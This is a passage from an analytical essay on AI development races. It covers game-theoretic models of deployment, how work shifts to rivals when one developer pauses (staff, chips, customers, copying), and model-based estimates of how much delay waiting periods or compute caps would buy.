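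The 41% assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic because developers read the same papers, use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one goes ahead would stay at 10% however many developers there were. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be 25% with five developers and 38% with ten.

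Correlated errors also make it less useful to require a majority of developers to agree before going ahead. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least three of five wrongly judge the step safe is under 1%. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single developer. A vote helps most when the voters have done their own tests, and adding outside evaluators with different methods may improve it more than adding another company with the same ones.

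Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't clearly support this, and Bostrom and colleagues concede the point. Many useful things began with somebody ignoring the consensus. The objection has less force against waiting to build a dangerous AI system, because a group that waits too long can still go ahead later. It is still a fair reason not to apply the principle to everything.

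The economist Martin Weitzman described a similar problem that doesn't need any mistakes. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, and it may be cheap enough for one country to do alone. If countries want different amounts of cooling, the one that wants the most decides for everyone:

*X* = max *x*ᵢ

Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem, in contrast to the free rider problem, in which people contribute too little. He suggested requiring a supermajority vote before anyone acts.

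An AI developer could also be a free driver if it minds the risk less than others do or wants the benefits sooner. Sharing test results can correct a developer that has misjudged the risk, but it will do little to change one that understands and accepts it. That developer needs different incentives or a rule it can't ignore. For now, the cost of training the most capable models limits potential free drivers to a handful of companies and states.

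### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't. Two players can deploy a powerful AI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. In the basic case, whoever deploys first takes the whole prize. The expected payoffs are

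deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

wait: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same on both lines, so it cancels. A player deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AI is worth 100 (*V*) and costs 10 to deploy, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 1,000 (*D*). The expected payoff is −20 for deploying first and −100 for waiting, so both players rush to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 11 to about 122. It widens as *D* grows, because a worse catastrophe gives more of the deployments that would happen anyway a negative expected payoff.

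In their model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes one, so it may as well try to win.

Tan's cancellation depends on the second line, which assumes that if this player waits, the other is certain to deploy at the same level of risk. If the other player instead deploys with probability *q*, waiting has a payoff of −*q*(1 − π)*D*. In the example, deploying is then better only if *q* is above 20%. If the loss from catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, deploying is better only if *q* is above 92%. So a bigger catastrophe strongly deters deployment unless each player is almost certain that the other will deploy.

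Waiting can also help if the other player deploys later and more safely. In the original example, waiting is the better choice only if the delay reduces the risk from 10% to below 2%. A delay of a few months probably wouldn't reduce it that much, but a delay of several years might.

Tan acknowledges that his model assumes the race is already under way and the opponent will accelerate by default. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable if the risk is high enough. Tan's result is best read as showing what follows if somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, and it gives no independent reason to believe that somebody will.

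The model explains why worried developers race. Suppose a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.90 and its rival's with probability 0.85. In the example, going first is then worth an extra 50, which is the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the players who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to go first, provided they trust themselves more than they trust others. If both players think their own AI is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

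The other important assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, going first becomes less attractive, and with equal shares there is no reason to hurry. In the example, *S* has to reach 44% before waiting is better, so a token profit-sharing scheme wouldn't be enough. Tan also considers making the first player post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The bond would have to be 2*D* to produce the best outcome for both players together, which he accepts nobody could pay if *D* represents global ruin. A smaller bond would still help somewhat.

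In ordinary business the follower's share is well above zero, since several AI companies sell similar models to the same customers. The winner-takes-all assumption is a prediction that the first company or country to reach AGI will gain a permanent advantage over everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* treats the size of that advantage as a variable and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Developers who expect a smaller advantage have less reason to race, whether or not they agree about the danger.

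### Races without a finish line

In Tan's model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', the race ends once somebody deploys. There is no later round in which players could punish each other for going too fast, so the threat of punishment can't slow anyone down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that compete indefinitely and can change speed at any time.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. While the leading firm's capability is beyond what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Even if the firms pause, the risk continues until safety research catches up. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In this model, pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

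In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing by both firms isn't.

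As an illustration, suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and safety advances at half of full speed. The thresholds are then 5% and 15% a year. At a 4% annual risk of disaster, the firms would race and be happy to do so, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Between the thresholds, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. A firm loses by slowing down without that understanding. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small head start slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A leader with even a slight concern for the public might accept a loss that small, though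 the model doesn't show how large the loss would be in reality.

Secrecy weakens the threat. If a firm can hide its progress for *L* months, it can build a lead worth *L*(1 − *g*) months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. With *g* at one half, a six-month delay gives it a three-month lead. Between the thresholds, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. This model gives a stronger argument for openness than the earlier ones, because each firm uses information about its rival to decide whether to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

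*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, complicates this. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from pushing the technology further rather than from having it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. If firms find out too slowly, endless racing is also stable. The outcome also depends on trust, which is each firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than the type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

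States might use rewards as well as threats. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the gains from being first are large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states.

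Removing the finish line doesn't always make a race safer. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, both sides took fewer precautions when the loser's tests could also cause disasters, because each side got only part of the benefit of its own care. The threat in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works only on a firm that prefers pacing to racing. In the earlier three-actor example, C never waits for evidence, so A and B can't restrain it by threatening to race. They would need to change what C gains from going ahead.

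### When safety doesn't cost speed

Armstrong and colleagues subtract all of a team's safety from its score, so every precaution slows the team down. Some precautions don't. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both easier to control and easier to sell. Suppose that only a fraction *f* of a team's safety counts against its score. The two-team formula becomes

*s* = μ / (2*ef*)

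If half of all precautions don't slow the teams down, the teams choose twice as much safety. When μ and *e* are both 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Research that lets developers add safety with less delay could therefore do a lot of good without any agreement between them. It wouldn't remove the problem of timing, though, because waiting is a precaution that always slows a developer down.

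In Stafford and colleagues' model, research that makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer may tempt states that were holding back to use it. In one example with low hostility, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which they wait or use safer versions. Cutting the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk. Further cuts do reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying the most powerful version they can. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the research instead reduces how much precautions slow teams down.

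In all of these models, one developer's technical progress has no direct effect on another's, an omission that matters for a developer thinking of stopping. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models a firm's capability depends only on how fast that firm chooses to go. Rivals do react to one another's choices, but if the leader stops, they don't have less to copy and don't gain its staff, chips or customers.

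## Where the work goes when one developer stops

If a leading developer stopped, its researchers could join other companies, its cloud providers could rent the chips it had used to someone else, and its customers and investors could take their money elsewhere. Displacement is the resulting speed-up of other developers. Stopping would also slow followers that copy the leader, because they learn from its published methods, released models and demonstrated results, and it would no longer produce new ones.

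People in the industry often say that if they don't build a dangerous system, someone else will. This is a claim about how much of one developer's work others would replace, and how soon. Nobody has measured this well for AI, but economists have studied a similar question in climate policy for decades.

### Carbon leakage

When one country taxes carbon emissions, its factories may lose business to factories abroad, which then emit more. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as

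leakage rate = extra emissions abroad / emissions cut at home

At a rate of 30%, a country that cuts 100 tonnes causes 30 extra tonnes elsewhere, so the world still emits 70 tonnes less.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pools the results of 25 modelling studies. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper, estimates leakage from trade in manufactured goods among 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) models a carbon tax in Denmark alone.

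| | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Models of emissions trading (Chen and colleagues) | −8% to 90%, mean 27% |
| Trade in manufactured goods (*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*) | median 3%, mean 14% |
| Carbon tax in Denmark (Beck and colleagues) | about 70% |

Caron's 2022 review, *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, sums up the field in its subtitle as "some, but not too much, probably". But leakage can be much higher for a small actor in a shared market. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the example of a Dutch carbon price on power stations. If the Netherlands imports more electricity from its neighbours instead, their power stations may emit as much extra as the Dutch ones cut, a leakage rate of 100%.

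Leakage falls as more countries restrict emissions. Chen and colleagues find that covering another 10% of global emissions lowers the estimated rate by about 4.7 percentage points. In one study they review, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. The rate can also be negative, because a country that restricts emissions may develop cleaner technology that others adopt.

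Several of these mechanisms have close equivalents in AI. When a country burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, when a developer buys fewer chips, more are left for its rivals. A single AI company is also more like Denmark than the European Union, since it has several competitors ready to serve its customers.

The comparison with carbon emissions fails because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, whereas the effect of AI progress on the date depends on which developer makes it. Extra progress by a developer far behind the leaders may not affect the date at all, while a little extra progress by the next developer in line brings it forward. So a displacement rate of 30% would not mean that a company giving up ten months of progress delays the date by seven months. Stopping can even bring the date forward. Suppose a company stops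 and its best researchers join a rival that is a month behind but has far more chips. The rival might then build a dangerous system sooner than the first company would have.

### Researchers

Researchers can change employers quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote in a letter that Microsoft had promised positions for all of them (South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). They stayed because Altman got his job back. If they had left, they could have resumed much of their work quickly, because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Researchers who join a rival without such a licence have to leave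 their code and data behind, so they need more time to resume their work after they move.

In normal times people leave one by one, and many go to direct competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the British company Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others founded companies, such as David Silver, whose Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Some founders later return to a large developer. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, left in the summer of 2026. Days later, Weng was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems (Axios' *AI's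 talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026)).

Several things limit how much departing staff would speed up a developer's rivals. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) found that companies retain staff with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements. Chinese developers draw on a different pool of talent (Fortune, 2026), so people leaving an American company would mostly speed up other American companies. New hires would also have to share their employer's chips, so a rival that doubled its research staff would not double its speed.

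A company that stops capability research also doesn't have to dismiss anyone. It could move its researchers to safety work, and those who joined because the company was cautious would probably stay. Others would leave, as some did at DeepMind after Google pushed the lab towards products and away from the open-ended research that had attracted its scientists.

### Chips and investment

Chips can change hands in weeks. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. Anthropic was very short of capacity, as Dario Amodei said its revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).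 While developers are this short of capacity, one of them would probably take any chips another gave up.

The new user may not be able to do the same work with those chips, though. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training xAI's own models, so Anthropic uses it to serve customers. This could still speed up Anthropic's research if it frees better chips elsewhere.

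Other companies can also take over data-centre capacity before it is finished. In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped two gigawatts of data-centre projects in the United States and Europe (DCD, a trade publication). Microsoft did so mainly because it had decided not to support more training by OpenAI, and Google and Meta took over some of the capacity (Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*).

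Displacement through chips should be highest in a short pause. For a few months the supply is nearly fixed, as in the Dutch electricity example, so other developers can use the chips that one developer doesn't. Over several years, manufacturers respond to the orders they expect, so they will make fewer chips if one large buyer drops out and its rivals don't order more. The developer that stops could also keep its chips for safety research and for serving customers, if it can afford to. If it gives them up, the companies it rents them from will look for other customers. The largest cloud companies had committed more than $700 billion to future data-centre leases by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026), and they have to pay whether or not any particular developer is still training models.

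Investors can move money even faster, but they may take it out of AI instead of investing it in a rival. After the news about Microsoft's leases, shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom fell 5%, and shares in the server maker Super Micro fell 9% (Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*). If investors had been sure that other companies would take over everything Microsoft gave up, they would have had little reason to sell. But this is weak evidence, because other news may also have moved prices that week.

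A follower's investors also rely on the leader to show that the next step is possible and that customers will pay for it. If the leader stops, they lose that proof and may become less willing to fund the follower. Investors will be discouraged if the leader stops because its research has stalled, but if it stops because its new model is alarmingly capable, everyone learns that the method works, much as Stalin learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.

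### Customers and relocation

The best recent test of how fast customers switch developers came in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon stopped doing business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*), reportedly worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

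Reports differ on how fully OpenAI agreed to supply what Anthropic had refused to. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that Altman agreed to allow all lawful uses and negotiated technical safeguards. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes OpenAI's conditions as functionally identical to Anthropic's. If Tom's Hardware is right, the Pentagon found a new supplier within hours but did not gain permission for the uses Anthropic had tried to prevent.

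Consumers moved the other way. On the Saturday after the deal, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT was 295% higher than the day before (Sensor Tower (2026)), and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. Axios noted that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)).

Anthropic had refused only two uses of its models, however, and was still improving them. Customers would be less loyal to a company whose models had stopped getting better. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that models within 150 points of the top score on the Arena leaderboard account for 70% of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader has grown 2.4-fold, so customers have more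 alternatives than before. A company that stopped would therefore probably keep most of its customers at first and lose them over some months as it fell behind. Some would stay longer because they had built products around its models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that such experience with one family of models favours staying with it.

Relocation matters mainly if a government imposes the slowdown. Chen and colleagues found studies of the European and Chinese carbon markets in which companies responded by investing elsewhere. AI has no comparable case, since no government has yet imposed a slowdown. A company can open a foreign office in weeks, but a large data centre needs land, power and tens of thousands of chips. American export controls also limit where the chips can go.

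### Why a leader's pause slows a follower that copies

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a simple model of copying. If *a* is the follower's speed from its own research, *G* is the gap in capability between leader and follower, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes by copying each month, then

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

When the leader stops, the follower doesn't slow down straight away, because it can still learn from the leader's past work. But as it gets closer, *G* shrinks and it has less left to copy, until it draws level and has only its own research.

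Suppose the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. The equation implies that about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six, slowing to a fifth of its original speed by the time it catches up. If catching up still took twelve months, the initial share from copying would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

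Gan took the twelve months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The 80% follows from that judgement, so it isn't independent evidence that the judgement is right. In a fuller version of the model, where AI speeds up research, the figure is 81%. In that version, a follower that has caught up advances at only about 13% of the speed the leader would have managed from the same point. If dangerous AI lies well beyond the leader's present ability, the follower's slow progress after catching up could matter more than the time it takes to catch up.

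This works only if every developer worth copying stops. If only one of the three leading American companies stopped, a Chinese follower could copy the other two.

How much followers gain from copying is uncertain. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers distilled commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by training a small open-weight model on those models' worked solutions. The small model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%, so nearly all the benefit came from the worked steps. The steps helped much less on MATH, a harder test, where accuracy reached 16% at best, compared with 11% from answers alone.

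Copying may also work worse for the abilities that matter most. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that models trained by imitation tend to do badly on long tasks, even when they come close to the original on benchmarks. It concludes that it is still unclear how much of a leader's advantage rivals can copy. But a competitor can benefit from copying without matching the leader. In the economic model in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a company that distils always has either lower costs or better training data than one that doesn't.

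A leader can also reduce copying without stopping, by publishing and releasing less. It can't take back what it has already released, because others will have kept copies of any weights it published. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers to prevent competitors from benefiting, according to Nolan. The founder of Zeki Data says DeepMind's staff losses worsened as its publication rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to scientists. If so, secrecy reduces copying but increases displacement.

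Publishing more could also slow development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that all publish every finding at once, and finds that they slow to the pace a common rule would set because none of them can get ahead. Real companies, however, publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they release. Partial openness could therefore give followers more to copy without removing the leader's reason to race.

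### How rivals respond to restraint

Rivals may also change their plans when one company stops, even if they gain none of its staff or chips. In the same model, Gan starts with three identical companies that each spend 50% of their computing power on making AI more capable. If one of them cuts this to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%, because each now expects to win more often and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the same cut by all three would achieve.

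When one developer holds back slightly, whether its rivals slow down or speed up depends on how much the winner gets. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at this boundary, so slightly different numbers could easily reverse the rivals' response.

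Restraint can also change what people expect of a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and that almost every time a few had done so, other companies became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it, and practices that help with recruitment are much easier to adopt than a halt. A rival that publishes more safety tests to attract staff might not be willing to stop training to attract them.

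### Cautious companies that speed up the field

A new company founded by people who worry about AI can speed up its rivals through the same mechanisms in reverse. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit. Google researchers later invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and built chatbots of their own, but Google was slow to release them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared an internal "code red" and opened its own chatbot to the public within four months. Altman may have been right that Google would develop AI eventually, but OpenAI made Google move faster.

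Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and at first it tried to avoid this effect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That delayed the first popular chatbot by several months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot were reportedly one reason OpenAI hurried, so Anthropic may have sped up its rival even without releasing Claude.

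In his November 2026 essay, Amodei admits a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He writes that a leading company has more influence over the others' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate how much its presence has sped up AI development.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a third company could shorten the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts about 28 months with two identical companies and 18 with a third. These numbers are illustrative, and a third company that was more careful than the other two would do less damage. It would still have to do a lot of good to make up for the lost time, which it could do if its safety research were good enough and its rivals adopted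 it.

A company that regrets joining the race also can't undo the acceleration it caused just by leaving. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its former staff would still know how to build frontier models, and its investors would still have seen that a start-up can catch up with Google.

### Testing the replacement argument

When one developer stops, whether and how soon another takes over the work depends on what the work requires. OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours because it already had a suitable product. After Anthropic held back a chatbot, OpenAI took several months to release one. If a company stopped trying to build the most capable model yet, and the others depended on copying it, a replacement might take much longer. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show how much work would move to other developers during a long one.

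The argument is probably close to true now for any one of the three leading American companies, because the other two would reach its level within weeks even if they hired none of its researchers and rented none of its chips. But it gets weaker as more of them stop. If all three stopped, the replacement would have to come mainly from China, where developers are about six months behind and have far fewer chips. They would also find it hard to hire the American companies' staff, and would soon have less American work to copy.

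The argument can also fail when a company applies it only to the work it wants to excuse. Amodei's case for Anthropic is that the industry is less dangerous than it would be without the company, which implies that nobody else would have done all of its safety work. A company can believe without contradiction that rivals would replace its capabilities research but not its safety research. But it needs evidence for both beliefs, and that evidence should include how many months rivals would take to replace the capabilities research.

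## Calculating how much time a slowdown buys

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how far a pause would delay the deadline. Suppose a leader is about to build a dangerous system and pauses for *p* months instead. The nearest follower is *g* months behind at its present speed. During the pause its speed, as a multiple of its present speed, becomes

*v* = 1 − *c* + *d*

where *c* is the share of its speed that it loses because it has less to copy, and *d* is the share it gains from displacement. The follower gets there after *g*/*v* months and the leader after *p*, so

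delay = min(*p*, *g*/*v*)

Nobody has measured *c* or *d* for any developer, so these values are only illustrative. The leader pauses for 12 months in each case.

| | *g* | *c* | *d* | *v* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower relies heavily on copying | 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 months |
| The follower loses nothing and gains from displacement | 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5 months |
| One American company stops and its close rivals don't | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 months |

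In all three cases the follower arrives before the pause ends, so the rest of the pause gains no time. With a six-month gap, a 12-month pause gains the full 12 months only if *v* is 0.5 or less, so the follower would have to lose at least half its speed even after displacement.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that this could happen. It puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months but estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, the same figure that Gan's model of copying used. These estimates imply an average *v* between 0.33 and 0.67.

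The formula assumes that the leader is about to build dangerous AI. Suppose instead that the leader is 12 months away and stops for good, and that the follower, six months behind, has 18 months of work left. At a *v* of 0.7, the follower needs 25.7 months, so the delay is 13.7 months. At a *v* of 1.2, it needs only 15 months, so the delay is 3 months. If the leader had been 30 months away, a follower with a *v* of 1.2 would take 36/1.2 = 30 months, and stopping would gain no time. If the leader had been even further away, stopping would make dangerous AI arrive sooner. So a leader gains more time by stopping early if it expects its followers to slow down, and by waiting if it expects them to speed up. However, *v* would change over such a long period, especially once the follower had nothing left to copy.

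A pause of *p* months may also delay the leader by less than *p*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a company that resumes training. It might continue at its old rate, or it might jump to where it would have been without the pause, because chips and ideas kept accumulating. AI Impacts thinks the truth is in between. If a company recovers half the lost time, a 12-month pause well before the dangerous level delays it by only six months. A company that pauses just before that level has no time to catch up before reaching it, but may then move through the levels beyond it unusually fast. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that chips left idle during an international agreement could produce very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed.

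### What the AI Futures Project's model estimates

Most current proposals would slow AI research without stopping it. For these, *p* is how much the slowdown delays the leader's own date. Estimating *p* requires a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, which has three stages.

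The first stage extends the trend in METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, until AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model steepens the trend as AI helps with research, and flattens it if chips or researchers become harder to add. The second stage covers "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do AI research without people. In the third stage, AI improves itself. Progress then keeps accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until more chips arrive.

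In December 2026, Lifland used the group's modelling to estimate the effect of a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei had proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic had committed to trying 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, published the same week, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest model separately for superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything.

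| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next because the rule applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research late, so the next one arrives late and then has to wait as well. But research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock point out. A 60-day wait therefore delays superintelligence by only about twice that long, even though many models have to wait.

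A one-off delay to training gains much less time. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one run of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the rest of the company's research continues, the postponed run can use what researchers learn in the meantime, so the company recovers more than nine-tenths of the lost time. This is very close to the second of AI Impacts' two possibilities.

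All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The ones for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Only some of the inputs to the 2025 version came from data, and its creators described the rest as intuitive guesses. That version put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, mostly because they had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. By August 2026, their own median estimates had moved earlier again, to between 2027 and 2030.

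Estimates of a delay should be more reliable than estimates of a date, because an error that shifts the slowed and unslowed dates equally cancels out. An error about how quickly AI speeds up research doesn't cancel out, and this is what forecasters know least about. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 40% chance that it would take more than three years. Gould and Bostock got similar results, but they used the same group's model, so the agreement only checks the arithmetic.

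The estimates also depend on who follows the rule. The 2025 version follows the progress of a single AI project, so its delays are best read as values of *p* for a developer that complies. The deadline moves by the same amount only if no other developer reaches it first. Suppose the leader alone adopts a waiting period and its nearest American rival is six weeks behind. A 14-day period delays the leader by two to four weeks, which is less than the gap, so the deadline moves by the full delay. A 60 to 90 day period delays the leader's automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, but the rival would reach that point six weeks into the delay. If all three leading American companies complied, the delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within a six-month lead over China.

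### Choosing what to slow down

Another method is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that capping this research at 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. That is a much longer delay than a 60 to 90 day waiting period would bring, but the rule is also much harsher. In the paper's example of a company today, 64% of computing power goes to this research and 19% to serving customers. A year's delay would also be longer than a six-month lead over China, so Chinese developers would have to slow down too, by choice or because they had less to copy, for the lead to last.

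Cutting a company's computing power doesn't slow its research in proportion, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first. If a tenfold cut makes research 2.5 times slower, a cut from 64% to 15% would make it only about 1.8 times slower. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power used to develop each one. It suggests that caps on computing power alone would not do much to stop such innovations. However, the computing power needed for the more demanding ones has doubled every year, so a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time.

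A cap also requires somebody to decide which work counts as capabilities research, which is hard because a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. In August the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid that decision. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that used the published share to improve its models would do all the work and hand the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. They could also pay another company to generate training data for them, so the proposal would bar them from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

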